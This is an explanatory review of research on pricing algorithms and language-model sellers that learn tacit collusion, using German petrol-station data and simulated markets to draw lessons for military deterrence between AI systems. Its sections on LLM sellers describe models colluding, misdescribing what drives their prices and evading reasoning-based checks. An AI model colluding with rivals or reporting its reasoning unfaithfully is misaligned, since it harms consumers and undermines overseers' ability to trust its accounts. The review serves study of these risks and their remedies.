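The scripted opponent's threat was credible, because it was certain to be carried out, but it failed because nothing in the program's table reflected it. A trained program's only input is the last two prices, so it cannot detect the rule behind them, and once frozen it cannot learn from being punished. A state's deterrent could likewise be fully credible and still fail against a system that had trained against a different opponent.

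### New partners

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had already tested frozen programs with new partners, in a version of the market with 20 prices. Pairs that had trained together captured between 70 and 87 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. When programs instead played partners from other training runs, which differed only in their random numbers, profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there however long the programs played. Profits fell most when the new rival had the same costs as the old one, or nearly the same.

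Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where a policy fits its training conditions so closely that it fails elsewhere. Two pairs of programs could settle at the same high price but respond quite differently to a price cut, so the responses of a program from one pair did not fit those of a program from the other.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the swap with 2,000 random pairings of their own frozen programs and got the same result.

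| What the program faced | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| Its training partner | 0.669 |
| A program from another pair | 0.134 |
| A program from another pair that had settled at the same price | 0.138 |
| Nine scripted opponents, on average | 0.155 |
| An opponent that always charges the competitive price | 0.12 |
| An opponent that always charges the monopoly price | 0.22 |

An index of 0.134 means a price of about 1.53. Two sellers charging that price would each earn the competitive profit plus about 22 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. That is close to the 20 percent that Calvano and colleagues saw just after they gave the programs new partners. In 7.4 percent of the new pairings, prices averaged less than the competitive level, so those programs did worse than if they had never learned to collude.

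The researchers agree about the collapse but draw different lessons from it. Calvano and colleagues let their programs keep learning with their new partners, without random choices. Profits quickly recovered to somewhat below their original level, and learning ended in less than a tenth of the time it had first taken. When they turned random choices back on, profits returned to the original level. They took this as a sign that offline training may not be useless after all. In the version by Eschenbaum and colleagues, continued learning also restored fairly high profits, but they thought the learning was too slow for a real market.

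Recovery takes tens of thousands of periods. If prices change once an hour, 40,000 periods last more than four and a half years, and for part of that time the programs keep trying prices that worked only with their old partners. Sellers might survive that, but two armed forces that had to relearn restraint this way would be fighting while they learned.

In some of the markets they tested, mainly those with higher costs, Eschenbaum and colleagues did find one kind of program that learned high prices and kept charging them with new partners. Because these programs could observe only their own last price, not their rival's, their high prices weren't backed by any threat to punish a price cut. A rival free to choose its own price could undercut them without provoking a response.

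Colluding with people is even harder. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful programs learned the same forgiving policy as in den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, but their results varied greatly against people, who used many different strategies. Agents trained to play the board game Diplomacy also do badly with unfamiliar partners. A military system would normally face an opponent it had not trained with, often one with human commanders, so the index of 0.134 is probably a better guide than 0.669.

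### High prices with no threat behind them

If punishment doesn't fully explain the high prices, something else must help hold them up, and researchers have found several mechanisms that need no threat. Some depend on information the programs don't use. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose work den Boer and colleagues summarise, had learning programs also calculate what every price they didn't charge would have earned in the same period, and update the estimates for all prices together instead of one at a time. Prices then fell to the competitive level.

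Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), explain how this kind of ignorance can keep two programs cooperating. Their programs play a prisoner's dilemma, the game in Harrington's example, with no memory of earlier moves. Suppose both have been defecting for some time, so that each has a low estimate of what defection earns. If both then happen to cooperate at about the same time, each earns more than before and keeps cooperating. Neither has recently defected against a cooperating partner, so its estimate for defection stays too low. Each program's error helps sustain the other's, an effect Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. Monitoring plays little part, since neither program checks for defection. Banchio and Mantegazza suggest that programs trained offline may be less prone to this coupling, which would apply to most military systems.

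High prices can also last when both sellers pursue profit competently. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study a seller that commits to a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run does at least as well as any single fixed price would have done. The competitor draws its price from the same probability distribution every period, regardless of what the first seller does, so it cannot threaten the first seller.

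A simple case shows why neither seller drives the price down. Suppose that costs are zero, customers always buy from the cheaper seller, and they will pay at most 1. The competitor charges 1 with probability 0.37 (that is, 1/e). Otherwise it picks a random price between 0.37 and 1, with odds set so that the chance of its price being above p is 0.37/p for any p in between. If the learning seller charges p, it earns p × 0.37/p on average, which is 0.37 whatever p is. A lower price wins more customers but earns less from each, and the two effects cancel out. The learning seller may as well charge just under 1, and a tiny change in the odds makes that its best choice. The competitor then makes the sale whenever it picks a lower price, which also earns it 0.37 on average. Together they earn 0.74 of what a monopolist would, the same fraction that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically.

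They also prove that if the first seller uses a somewhat stricter learning algorithm, the competitor can choose its prices with fixed probabilities such that neither seller would gain by switching algorithms. If both sellers use the stricter algorithm, prices become competitive. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, the computer scientist Jason Hartline argues that when only one seller uses it, the result isn't collusion, because collusion takes two. The law may need to settle that question, but for deterrence it matters more that two rivals can show restraint indefinitely without either threatening the other.

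The method real firms are most likely to use may be simpler than any of these. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, model sellers that fit a straight line to their own past prices and sales, charge the price that looks most profitable on that line, and ignore their competitors. Suppose a seller's true sales are 12 − 3 × its own price + its rival's price, and costs are zero. The competitive price is then 2.40 and the monopoly price is 3.00. If the rival's price has risen and fallen with the seller's own, each increase of 1 seems to lose only two customers instead of three, because the rival's increase sends one back. The fitted line is 12 − 2 × price, and the most profitable price on it is 3.00. The seller therefore charges the monopoly price because it underestimates how many customers a price cut would bring in.

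The prices do not have to move together at the start. Baek and colleagues prove that if the sellers begin by trying random prices with similar averages, all on the same side of the competitive price, their later prices will move together and end up above the competitive level. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible starting points meet these conditions. Simulations based on the rental market in Greater Boston gave similar results.

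Restraint that depends on a mistaken estimate can end as soon as one side makes a better one. Asker and his co-authors lowered prices just by giving the pricing programs more information about the choices they hadn't made. If two military systems held back because both underestimated what an attack would gain, a better model on either side could end the peace, even if neither government had become more hostile.

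### Evidence that some of the punishment is real

In a 2023 paper that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso discuss, Calvano and his co-authors responded to this criticism by separating genuine collusion from spurious high prices, which last only because sellers don't recognise what they could gain by undercutting. They classed the outcomes of their 2020 training method as genuine because the programs responded to price cuts and because collusion depended on how much future profits counted. Their earlier result on memory also supports this classification, because removing memory should have made little difference to profits if rivals' responses had no influence on learning.

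Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did not repeat the tests on memory and the discount factor, and they do not deny that retaliation discourages simple price cuts. The two sets of results are consistent if each program learned from rivals' responses during training to avoid the cuts it had tried, but did not learn a rule that makes every kind of cheating unprofitable. In that case, the learned punishment would deter only unsophisticated attackers.

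Frick's neural-network programs, which learn much faster than Q-learning, may come closer to real deterrence. They need about six years of hourly price changes, and firms could not simply shorten this time, because each period has to be long enough for customers to react to a new price. In 36 percent of Frick's tests, a one-period price cut was unprofitable. Of those cuts, 83 percent remained unprofitable when he repeated them for five periods. This is a harder test than a single cut, but it doesn't involve a search for the best possible plan. Frick leaves the question of new partners to future work.

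In a run that Frick examined closely, prices climbed back to their high level after a small price cut, but after a larger one both programs settled near the competitive price and stayed there. Strategists would recognise this as a graduated response, and it shows that such programs can learn more than an automatic return to their usual prices. It also means one large mistake could permanently end the restraint.

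However, the average profit gain was only about 30 percent, less than the roughly 40 percent that, by Frick's benchmark, two sellers would make by choosing prices at random from the same range. Proximal policy optimisation, another modern learning method he tried, learned fastest and reached gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 periods, or seven months at one period per hour. But it charged high prices whatever the rival did, so it would not have punished a rival that undercut it.

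### Enforced restraint and untested restraint

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trace the profitable plans and the failures with new partners to the same cause. As a pair's random choices become rarer, it visits fewer of the 225 situations. The programs' estimates for the others stay as early random play left them, or even as they were before training began. Each program has a lot of information about the prices it usually charges but little about anything else, and its errors go uncorrected because it no longer tries anything else. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each side's beliefs fit everything it observes but may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer this explanation as an interpretation and do not prove it.

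It predicts that collusion will weaken when there are more possible prices but the same amount of training, because more of the table remains unexplored. The index fell as predicted, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. (Calvano and colleagues found a smaller decline, perhaps because they ran their sessions until the policies settled.) With 100 or 200 prices, nearly every pair ended up at about 1.58, which is also roughly the best price against a rival that chooses at random. In the 2020 design, that price has the highest value in each table before any learning takes place. Those pairs may have charged more than the competitive price mainly because they had hardly learned anything.

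Similarly, a long calm between two trained military systems may mean that each side has found that attacking isn't worthwhile, or only that neither has tried an attack that would be. The difference would show when something disturbed the routine, such as a software update or a planner with more computing power. In the pricing market, the first seller to find the profitable plan earns about a sixth more, and its rival can recover. A military system that found a worthwhile attack might use it to disarm the other side.

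Freezing a policy makes it predictable, but it also gives an opponent a fixed target. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could compute the best plan exactly because they had a copy of the rival's table and the table was small. An exact solution would be infeasible for a realistic military policy, but an attacker could train another program to search for weaknesses. A system that kept learning might fix a weakness after someone exploited it, which the 17.5 percent figure does not account for. In a conflict, though, the first successful attack may destroy the system before it can learn.

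These results come from table-based programs in one simulated market, with one demand formula and one discount factor. The argument that prices must eventually settle or repeat depends on the table being finite, and larger neural networks might learn real punishment rules. Most of the tests would still work on those networks and on military systems. Developers could freeze a system, give it opponents it has never met, and check whether it treats a conciliatory move as an attack and whether it refrains from attacking an opponent that is sure to retaliate. They could also search for the most profitable attack against it. Only this search would reveal an attack that neither side had tried, and an adversary with a copy of the system could run the same search.

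## German petrol stations that adopted pricing software

Nobody can freeze a competitor's program or replay a week with a different price in a real market, so evidence of collusion has to come from records of what firms charged. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used records from Germany's roughly 16,000 petrol stations and found that profit margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. Most of the detailed figures below come from an earlier version of the paper (2021), and the published results differ somewhat.

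### Every price in public within a minute

Since August 2013, German law has required petrol stations to report price changes within one minute to a government office, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels. The office passes the prices on to websites, phone apps and car navigation systems. Regulators were worried about tacit collusion and wanted to help drivers find the cheapest station, though studies disagree about whether the rule lowered prices. The rule also lets each station follow its rivals' prices almost in real time, and it gives economists a minute-by-minute record of the whole market. Assad and colleagues used the data from 2016 to 2018.

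They measured competition by the margin, which is the pump price of a litre minus tax and the regional wholesale price. The average margin was 8.3 cents on a pump price of 1.36 euros, so a price change that drivers would barely notice can matter a lot to a station.

Suppliers of pricing software advertise programs that take in a station's own prices, its rivals' prices, sales, costs, weather and traffic, and set prices using machine learning. A German trade magazine reported in December 2017 that software from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available to German stations since that summer. The identity of the main supplier is in dispute, because Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted a2i's software, while a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany.

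### Finding stations that adopted

Stations don't announce that they have bought pricing software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes, which statisticians call structural breaks, in how each station set its prices. For each week, they measured how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how long it took to respond to a rival's change. For each measure, they then compared behaviour before and after every week in a long window, and kept the week with the sharpest difference.

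A single break is weak evidence of adoption, and 13,133 stations had at least one. The researchers counted a station as an adopter only if it had breaks in two measures within four weeks of each other, which left 3,323 stations, about a fifth of all stations. More than half of these paired breaks fell in the spring or summer of 2017, when the software reportedly arrived. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six changes a day to nine, and those with a break in response time went from 64 minutes to 54.

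Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four economists, describe the published method in a short article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The method replaces the size of price changes with two new signs, how strongly a station's prices respond to crude oil prices and to local weather. These make the method more convincing, because a manager who decided to change prices more often would be unlikely to start tracking the weather as well. The method still cannot confirm that software caused the change in behaviour it detects.

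Comparing adopters with other stations would also be misleading, because adopters were in denser areas with more competitors and may have had better managers. A simple comparison showed almost no effect on margins. To avoid this bias, the researchers used an instrument, something that changes a station's chance of adopting but has no other influence on its margins. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had already adopted, which they took as a sign that headquarters was supporting the software with training or subsidies. When that share rose by 10 percentage points, a station's own chance of adopting rose by about 6.5 points. A headquarters with hundreds of stations is unlikely to choose its technology because of a new rival on one street, so a rise in margins that follows its decision probably isn't due to local conditions.

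As a check, the researchers substituted the adoption rate of an unrelated brand, and the effect disappeared. The instrument would still fail if headquarters changed its pricing policy in some other way at the same time. The researchers also used the quality of local broadband as an instrument, since most of this software runs over the internet. This second instrument avoids the problem with headquarters, and it gave similar but somewhat larger effects for individual stations. But the broadband data were too coarse to compare two stations in the same postcode area, and the most important result comes from those comparisons.

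### Where margins rose

The 2020 working paper by Assad and her co-authors reported a smaller effect where both stations adopted the pricing software than the later versions did.

| Change in margins after adoption | 2020 working paper | January 2021 version | Published article |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopting stations | not given separately | 9% | about 15% |
| Stations with a competitor in the same postcode area | 9% | 11% | increase |
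| Stations with no competitor there | no increase | no significant change | no increase |
| Two stations, one adopts | no change | no change | no change |
| Two stations, both adopt | 28% | 38% | almost 40%, counting three-station areas too |

The estimate was always imprecise, which makes the jump from 28 to 38 percent less alarming. In the 2021 version, margins in two-station areas rose by 3.2 cents a litre when both stations adopted the software, with a standard error of 1.2 cents. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.6 cents, or roughly 10 to 66 percent. Only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station areas ever had two adopters.

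The contrast with local monopolies is also weaker than the summary suggests. Margins rose by 0.9 cents at stations with competitors and by 0.3 cents at those without, but the second figure has a standard error of 0.5 cents, so the data don't rule out equal effects. The comparison within two-station areas is better evidence for collusion. If the software raised margins just by running a station better, they should have risen somewhat even when only one of the two stations adopted it, and there was no sign that they did.

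### A year before anything happened

Most of the rise in margins came more than a year after both stations had adopted the software. Margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months and 1.2 cents higher in the next six, but neither increase was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. After a year the increase was 3.9 cents. Assad and colleagues infer that the programs were slowly learning not to compete, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulations.

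The delay fits that explanation, but the programs in the main simulation learned far more slowly. They took 850,000 periods to settle, while a station that changes its price nine times a day makes only about 3,300 changes a year. If the German software learned not to undercut rivals within a year, it must have used a much faster method or learned mostly from past data. People could also have caused the delay. The researchers point out that human-run price-fixing cartels in vitamins and Canadian bread also took a long time to raise prices. Station owners may have needed a year to trust the software and stop interfering with it.

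Where two competing stations had both adopted the software, the chance that one would cut its price within five minutes of a cut by the other rose by 18 percentage points. The increase was about 6 points in the first six months and 23 points after a year. Responses to price rises did not become more common. Some increase in quick responses was to be expected, because the researchers had used response time to identify adopters. But that would not explain why only responses to price cuts increased, or why the increase was much smaller, about 2 points, where only one station had adopted.

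Undercutting also declined. In areas without adopters, the station that was usually more expensive charged less than its neighbour on about three days a month. Where both stations had adopted the software, this almost stopped. The estimate is shaky, though, because it implies a drop of 21 percentage points after a year from a starting level of only 10 percent, which is impossible.

Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learned from each other that undercutting is unprofitable. In the restraint condition, a period is the time a rival takes to respond. If a rival responds in five minutes instead of an hour, a seller that cuts its price has a twelfth as long to make extra sales, so even an impatient seller gains little by cutting.

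### Other ways to get the same figures

Readers of the study disagree about how strong its evidence is. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the working paper's figures as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted in order to collude. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the field, classifies the 2020 version as "weak positive" evidence. The second assessment seems more accurate, since nobody outside the companies knows what the programs were doing.

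a2i's published description of its method has three steps. The program collects data, including rivals' prices, uses a neural network to predict the results of different prices, and then picks the price that best meets the owner's goals. It doesn't mention trying out prices at random, as Q-learning does. Assad and colleagues acknowledge that this sounds like passive learning, and that a passive learner who only maximises today's profit cannot reach a collusive equilibrium. They reply that a program that plans a whole sequence of prices might still do so, and that other suppliers may use different methods.

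High prices might also come from software that competes badly, for instance by misjudging how customers respond. The researchers argue that margins would then have started high and fallen as the programs improved. This argument is not decisive, because prices in the model by Baek and colleagues start out random and only later drift above the competitive level.

A simple rule to match the nearest rival's price cuts would also explain the quick responses. Shell introduced a similar policy in 2015, promising loyalty-card holders the lowest price among the ten nearest stations, and two earlier studies found that average prices rose as a result. Assad and colleagues got similar results when they excluded Shell stations and their direct competitors. Other brands may still have used matching rules, but such a rule should work from its first day, so it wouldn't explain the year-long delay.

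*Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, by Brown and MacKay, explains how pricing software can raise prices without collusion. The software lets a firm commit to a rule for reacting to its rivals' prices, which changes how those rivals compete. In their model, prices rise most when one firm has much faster technology than the other. Assad and colleagues tested this by looking at stations that had not adopted the software but whose only rival had. Those stations' margins did not change, so Assad and colleagues accept that the model fits other markets, such as cold medicine, but it doesn't seem to describe the German petrol market.

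A shared supplier is harder to dismiss. If both stations in an area buy the same program, the supplier can pool their data and in effect coordinate their prices. Tenants have made this kind of accusation in lawsuits against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to American landlords. Clark and Ershov say that the German data don't show which program any station uses, and they urge competition authorities to find out. This gap matters more for deterrence than any other in the study. If one supplier set both stations' prices, the rivals were not restraining each other, and opposing armed forces will not buy their systems from a common supplier that sees both sides' data.

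### Evidence since then

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a similar field result from Musolff's 2022 work on Amazon, where sellers' repricing showed patterns consistent with tacit collusion. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people could choose to let a program set their prices. It found only limited evidence that delegating helped collusion. Participants kept overriding their programs or undercutting prices set by other people's programs, and fewer delegated over time. German station owners seem to have interfered less. According to one supplier, 80 to 90 percent of owners keep the default settings.

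A newer German rule shows that margins can rise without any learning by algorithms. From 1 April 2026, after the Iran war set off an energy crisis, a law allowed stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, but to cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) found that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant effect on diesel. The study covered about 15,000 stations for two weeks before and after the change, according to *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation*, a summary by ZEW, one of the two institutes behind the study. One likely reason for the rise is that a station cannot reverse a price cut until the next noon. By September, the hoped-for lower prices had not come and the future of the rule was before the Bundesrat, the upper house of parliament, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026).

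More information does not always weaken competition. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) examines a petrol market where competition weakened after an antitrust settlement ended one firm's access to detailed data on its rivals' prices. A firm that cannot see its rivals' price cuts cannot match them, and the researchers argue that this commits it to its own price. Every German station was under the one-minute rule throughout the German study, so we cannot tell from the data whether the software would have had the same effect without the rule.

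### What petrol stations can tell armed forces

If the German pattern carried over, a state that automated its forces while its opponent relied on human commanders should not expect either side to show more restraint. Both sides would need similar systems, and those systems might have to respond to each other several times a day for a year before restraint increased.

The stations' quick responses worked because matching a rival's price cut wins back the customers lost to it. Military systems can also be programmed to respond within five minutes, but a counterattack doesn't restore what the first attack destroyed. The stations could respond so fast only because the law made each one's exact price changes immediately visible to the other. Armed forces hide most of what they do, and a computer intrusion can go unnoticed for months. Rival states would have to create that visibility themselves,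 for example by agreeing to inspections or advance notice of troop movements, and even then they would see only the acts that both were willing to disclose.

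## Language models as sellers, and ways to stop them colluding

Q-learning programs need so much practice that den Boer and colleagues doubt they could collude in a real market. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can set prices without any practice. They are trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and then trained further to follow instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of these models in Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, and prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods. At one price change per hour, that is less than two weeks, compared with 97 years for the Q-learning programs. The latest version, from March 2026, adds a newer model.

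### How a language model sets a price

In each period, the model receives a prompt with instructions to maximise the user's long-run profit. The prompt includes the cost per unit, a price above which nobody will buy, and a record of the last 100 periods with both sellers' prices and the model's own sales and profit. It also includes two short files, one for plans and one for insights, which the model wrote in the previous period. The model replies with its observations, new versions of both files and a price. The prompt doesn't include the demand formula or any mention of collusion or retaliation.

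The files matter because the model keeps no memory from one period to the next. When GPT-4 was the only seller, it found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it had its files, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased both files after every period. The plans are ordinary business prose. One plan is to stay 25 to 50 cents below the competitor for a few rounds and watch how customers respond.

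A Q-learning program can respond sensibly to a price cut only if training has filled in the right row of its table, whereas a language model can respond to a cut it has never seen because its training text presumably covers price wars and retaliation at length. Fish and colleagues point out that nobody can yet trace a model's avoidance of price wars to particular documents. They add that court cases and research papers about collusion, including their own, may end up in future training text and strengthen that tendency.

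### A few words in the instructions

The main experiment used an early version of GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24, with 21 runs for each of two sets of instructions. Both sets told the model to pursue long-run profit and explore different strategies. The "profit wording" added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The "undercutting wording" allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

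Prices ended up above the competitive level with both wordings. With the undercutting wording, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive level and the monopoly price of 1.925. With the profit wording, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the maximum. The undercutting wording gave the model no new information. When the researchers asked the model whether pricing below the competitor would usually lead to more sales, it answered yes 20 times out of 20 with either wording.

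When sellers given the two different wordings competed, the one with the undercutting wording charged less and earned more. Restraint on price was profitable between two similar sellers but a disadvantage against a seller more willing to undercut.

Fish and colleagues also told the sellers that earlier profits are better than later ones. In theory, this lowers the discount factor and should weaken collusion. The average price barely changed (1.685, compared with 1.689 with the undercutting wording alone), and the plans mentioned price wars more often. The researchers speculate that any mention of the future, even one that plays it down, makes the model give it more weight.

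### What newer models do

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit wording. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Each seller earned 27.2 per period on average, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly. Two sellers who both charged 1.79 would earn about 32 each. So in some runs the sellers must have charged very different prices or charged more than the monopoly price, and the average price overstates how well they colluded.

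Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran the same set-up with GPT-5.2 and found a similar mismatch. The average price was above the monopoly level, but profits were only 27 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Only two of the eight sessions looked like a cartel. High prices therefore still occur with a model newer than GPT-4, but less consistently than the 2024 results suggested, and even GPT-5.2 is now a year old.

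### Plans, threats and what the models actually do

Fish and colleagues estimated how closely each GPT-4 seller's price followed its rival's price from the period before. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, the seller cut its own by about 1 cent with the profit wording and about a fifth of a cent with the undercutting wording. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment. But Tran and Yu calculate that in this market even a seller that cares only about current profit would respond to a 10-cent cut with a cut of 3 to 4 cents. By that standard, GPT-4's response was too weak to count as punishment, although the estimate of that response comes from ordinary price movements rather than deliberate cuts.

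Tran and Yu tested deliberate price cuts. They copied a running market, including the sellers' notes and the future random numbers, and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period. Any difference in the rival's later prices between the two markets was a response to the cut, apart from some noise in the models' output. Of nine language models that set prices from instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut, by matching it almost exactly, and most of the models that wrote about price wars never started one.

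The written plans have some influence on prices. Of the 88,419 sentences in GPT-4's plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues rewound their runs to an early period, replaced the plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the model choose again. This raised the price by an average of 0.039 over 3,024 trials, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both effects are small next to the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

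A model can also describe its own behaviour accurately and still collude. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared what nine models wrote about the influences on their prices with the influences found in the price data. In markets with three sellers, GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour best, yet it charged more than the competitive price. The most collusive model openly stated its cooperative intent but misdescribed what its prices responded to. Lee and Park conclude that reading a model's reasoning cannot be the only safeguard against collusion. It would be equally unwise to treat a military model's written plan to retaliate as proof that it would do so.

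### A warning, a penalty and a third seller

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three measures on sellers that used DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. Each measure had seven 300-period runs with each wording.

The simplest measure was a warning in the instructions that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise persistently high prices. The second was a penalty that reduced the profits shown to the sellers without telling them why. It starts from the same collusion index that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used, here written z, and has three steps:

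φ = 0.02 + 0.8 × max(0, z̄ − 0.2) + 0.5 × (any rise in z since the last period)

X = 0.9 × previous X + 0.15 × (own price − 1.473) × units sold

profit shown = profit − φX

Here z̄ is the average of z over the last 25 periods. The chance of detection is φ, which can't exceed 1 and stays at zero until there are 25 periods of data. X is the seller's accumulated damages, and prices below 1.473 add nothing to it.

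If both sellers hold the monopoly price, z̄ is 1 and φ is 0.66. Each seller overcharges its customers by about 16.5 per period, so X levels off at about 24.7 and the penalty at 16.3. The penalty cuts the profit shown from 33.8 to about 17.4, less than the sellers would earn by competing.

The third measure added a seller that charged a random price between 1.43 and 1.52. An extra seller makes the market more competitive, so Garra recalculated the competitive price for the other two as about 1.39 and their joint monopoly price as about 1.56. The table gives the collusion index for each measure, and the last row uses these new prices as benchmarks.

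| Measure | Profit wording: price | Index | Undercutting wording: price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.57 | 1.398 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.24 | 1.453 | −0.04 |
| Penalty | 1.508 | 0.08 | 1.432 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | −0.37 | 1.290 | −0.57 |

The penalty worked better than the warning, and the third seller pushed prices below even the new competitive level. But switching from the profit wording to the undercutting wording, with no measure in place, lowered the price by 0.33, compared with only 0.22 for the penalty.

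The penalty also lowered prices more than its effect on profits would explain. If both sellers had held a price of 1.65, each would have kept about 27 per period after the penalty, compared with about 24 at their actual average price of 1.51.

Garra reports that all three measures reduced the number of sentences about price wars in the sellers' plans, from 1,610 with no measure to 503 with the warning, 670 with the penalty and 160 with the third seller. However, the first figure seems to come from 42 runs and the others from 14 each. The averages per run would then be about 38 sentences with no measure, 36 with the warning, 48 with the penalty and 11 with the third seller. If so, the penalty lowered prices even though the sellers wrote about price wars more than they did with no measure.

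Seven runs of one model is a small sample, and Garra calls the results exploratory. The study didn't force any price cuts, so it doesn't show whether the measures changed how the sellers would respond to one.

### Training retaliation away

The other remedy, CURB, targets retaliation directly. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, designed it for Q-learning programs and simple neural networks, not language models. It builds on Abreu's theory of punishment. If a threat keeps prices high, the program making the threat must behave differently after a rival's price cut than after cooperation. CURB penalizes the program for that difference.

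It measures the difference by the total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all possible prices, of the gaps between two sets of probabilities. Suppose a program charges 1.78 with probability 0.9 and 1.54 with probability 0.1 after its rival cooperates, but 0.4 and 0.6 after a price cut. Each gap is 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. It would be 0 if the program ignored the cut, and 1 if it never charged the same price in both situations. The program then learns from a reduced reward:

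reward = profit − λ × distance

Profits are scaled so that each seller's monopoly profit is 1. With λ at 0.2, a distance of 0.5 costs the program a tenth of its monopoly profit every period, even when no seller has cut prices. CURB uses the last 500 periods to estimate the distance and treats any price below the recent median as a cut.

Sivachandran and Paleja present a theorem that if λ is large enough, learning cannot settle on an equilibrium held up by threats. In any punishment equilibrium that survives, prices follow the same path whether or not someone has deviated. The required strength is

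λ > (highest payoff − lowest payoff) / (ε − 2α)

where ε is the smallest distance that an effective threat can produce, and α is the error rate in telling price cuts from cooperation.

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. For the theorem to apply, λ would have to exceed the whole range of payoffs, since ε is at most 1. That range is about 1 in this market, but the experiments never set λ above 0.5. The proof also makes the doubtful assumption that Q-learning will prefer a different policy with a lower penalty. Q-learning's update formula compares individual prices, not whole policies. The penalty depends on the whole policy and is the same whichever price the program charges in a given period, so it doesn't change which price has the highest estimate.

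Even if the theorem holds, it doesn't guarantee competitive prices. Two programs that always charge the monopoly price, whatever the other does, never retaliate, so they incur no penalty. CURB therefore has a second part, called belief injection. Every 100 periods, each program receives five invented experiences in which it cut its price and its rival did not respond. These raise its estimate of what a price cut earns.

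Without CURB, the programs earned 88 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, averaged over 20 training runs. With λ at 0.2 or 0.5, they earned less than half a percent of it, and prices settled at or very near 1.473. A λ of 0.05 made little difference. At 0.2, the penalty alone only partly reduced collusion and the invented experiences alone hardly did, so CURB needed both. With three sellers, it also needed the stronger penalty of 0.5.

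Sivachandran and Paleja then forced one seller to cut its price. In ordinary pairs, the rival cut its price too, as in Calvano and colleagues' test. In pairs trained with only the penalty, set at 0.5, the rival didn't react.

### When restraint is the goal

Competition authorities want to break the kind of mutual restraint that deterrence planners want to preserve. A change that stops sellers colluding might therefore also stop two military systems from deterring each other, even unintentionally. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested military systems.

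Instructions are the easiest thing to change by accident. A seemingly harmless sentence about bold experiments and the benefits of undercutting changed DeepSeek's prices more than a penalty designed to lower them. An update that tells a military planning model to consider aggressive options, or reminds it of the advantages of moving first, might seem just as harmless. A developer couldn't rely on theory to predict the effect, since telling sellers to prefer early profits did almost nothing.

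Retraining can remove the ability to punish without any visible change in behaviour. Tran and Yu trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different opponents. Against copies of itself, it learned to charge close to the competitive price and ignore its rival. Against an opponent that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but never to punish. Against one that kept undercutting, it learned to match price cuts. When Tran and Yu then paired each model with a copy of itself, the non-punishing model and the best of the price-matching models earned the same profits, about 96 percent of the way to the monopoly level. Only the price-matching models could make a price cut unprofitable, and they did so in just four of nine training runs.

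A military system trained against a simulated enemy that always retaliates might likewise learn to be deterred without learning to deter anyone. A rival could also profit against the price-matching models by cutting its price by up to 5 percent, though not by 20 percent. An opponent could exploit a similar weakness in a military system with a series of small attacks.

A developer worried about escalation might unintentionally apply almost the same penalty as CURB to a deterrent, by penalising the system for becoming more aggressive after a provocation. Belief injection could also happen by accident, if the training simulations left out the enemy's response and taught the system that attacks go unanswered. In the pricing market, removing retaliation and making price cuts look safe did far more to reduce collusion together than either did alone. Two teams working on a military system could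 each make one of these changes without knowing about the other's.

The arrival of a third armed power could also disrupt restraint between two systems, as the random seller did in Garra's market and new partners did for the Q-learning programs.

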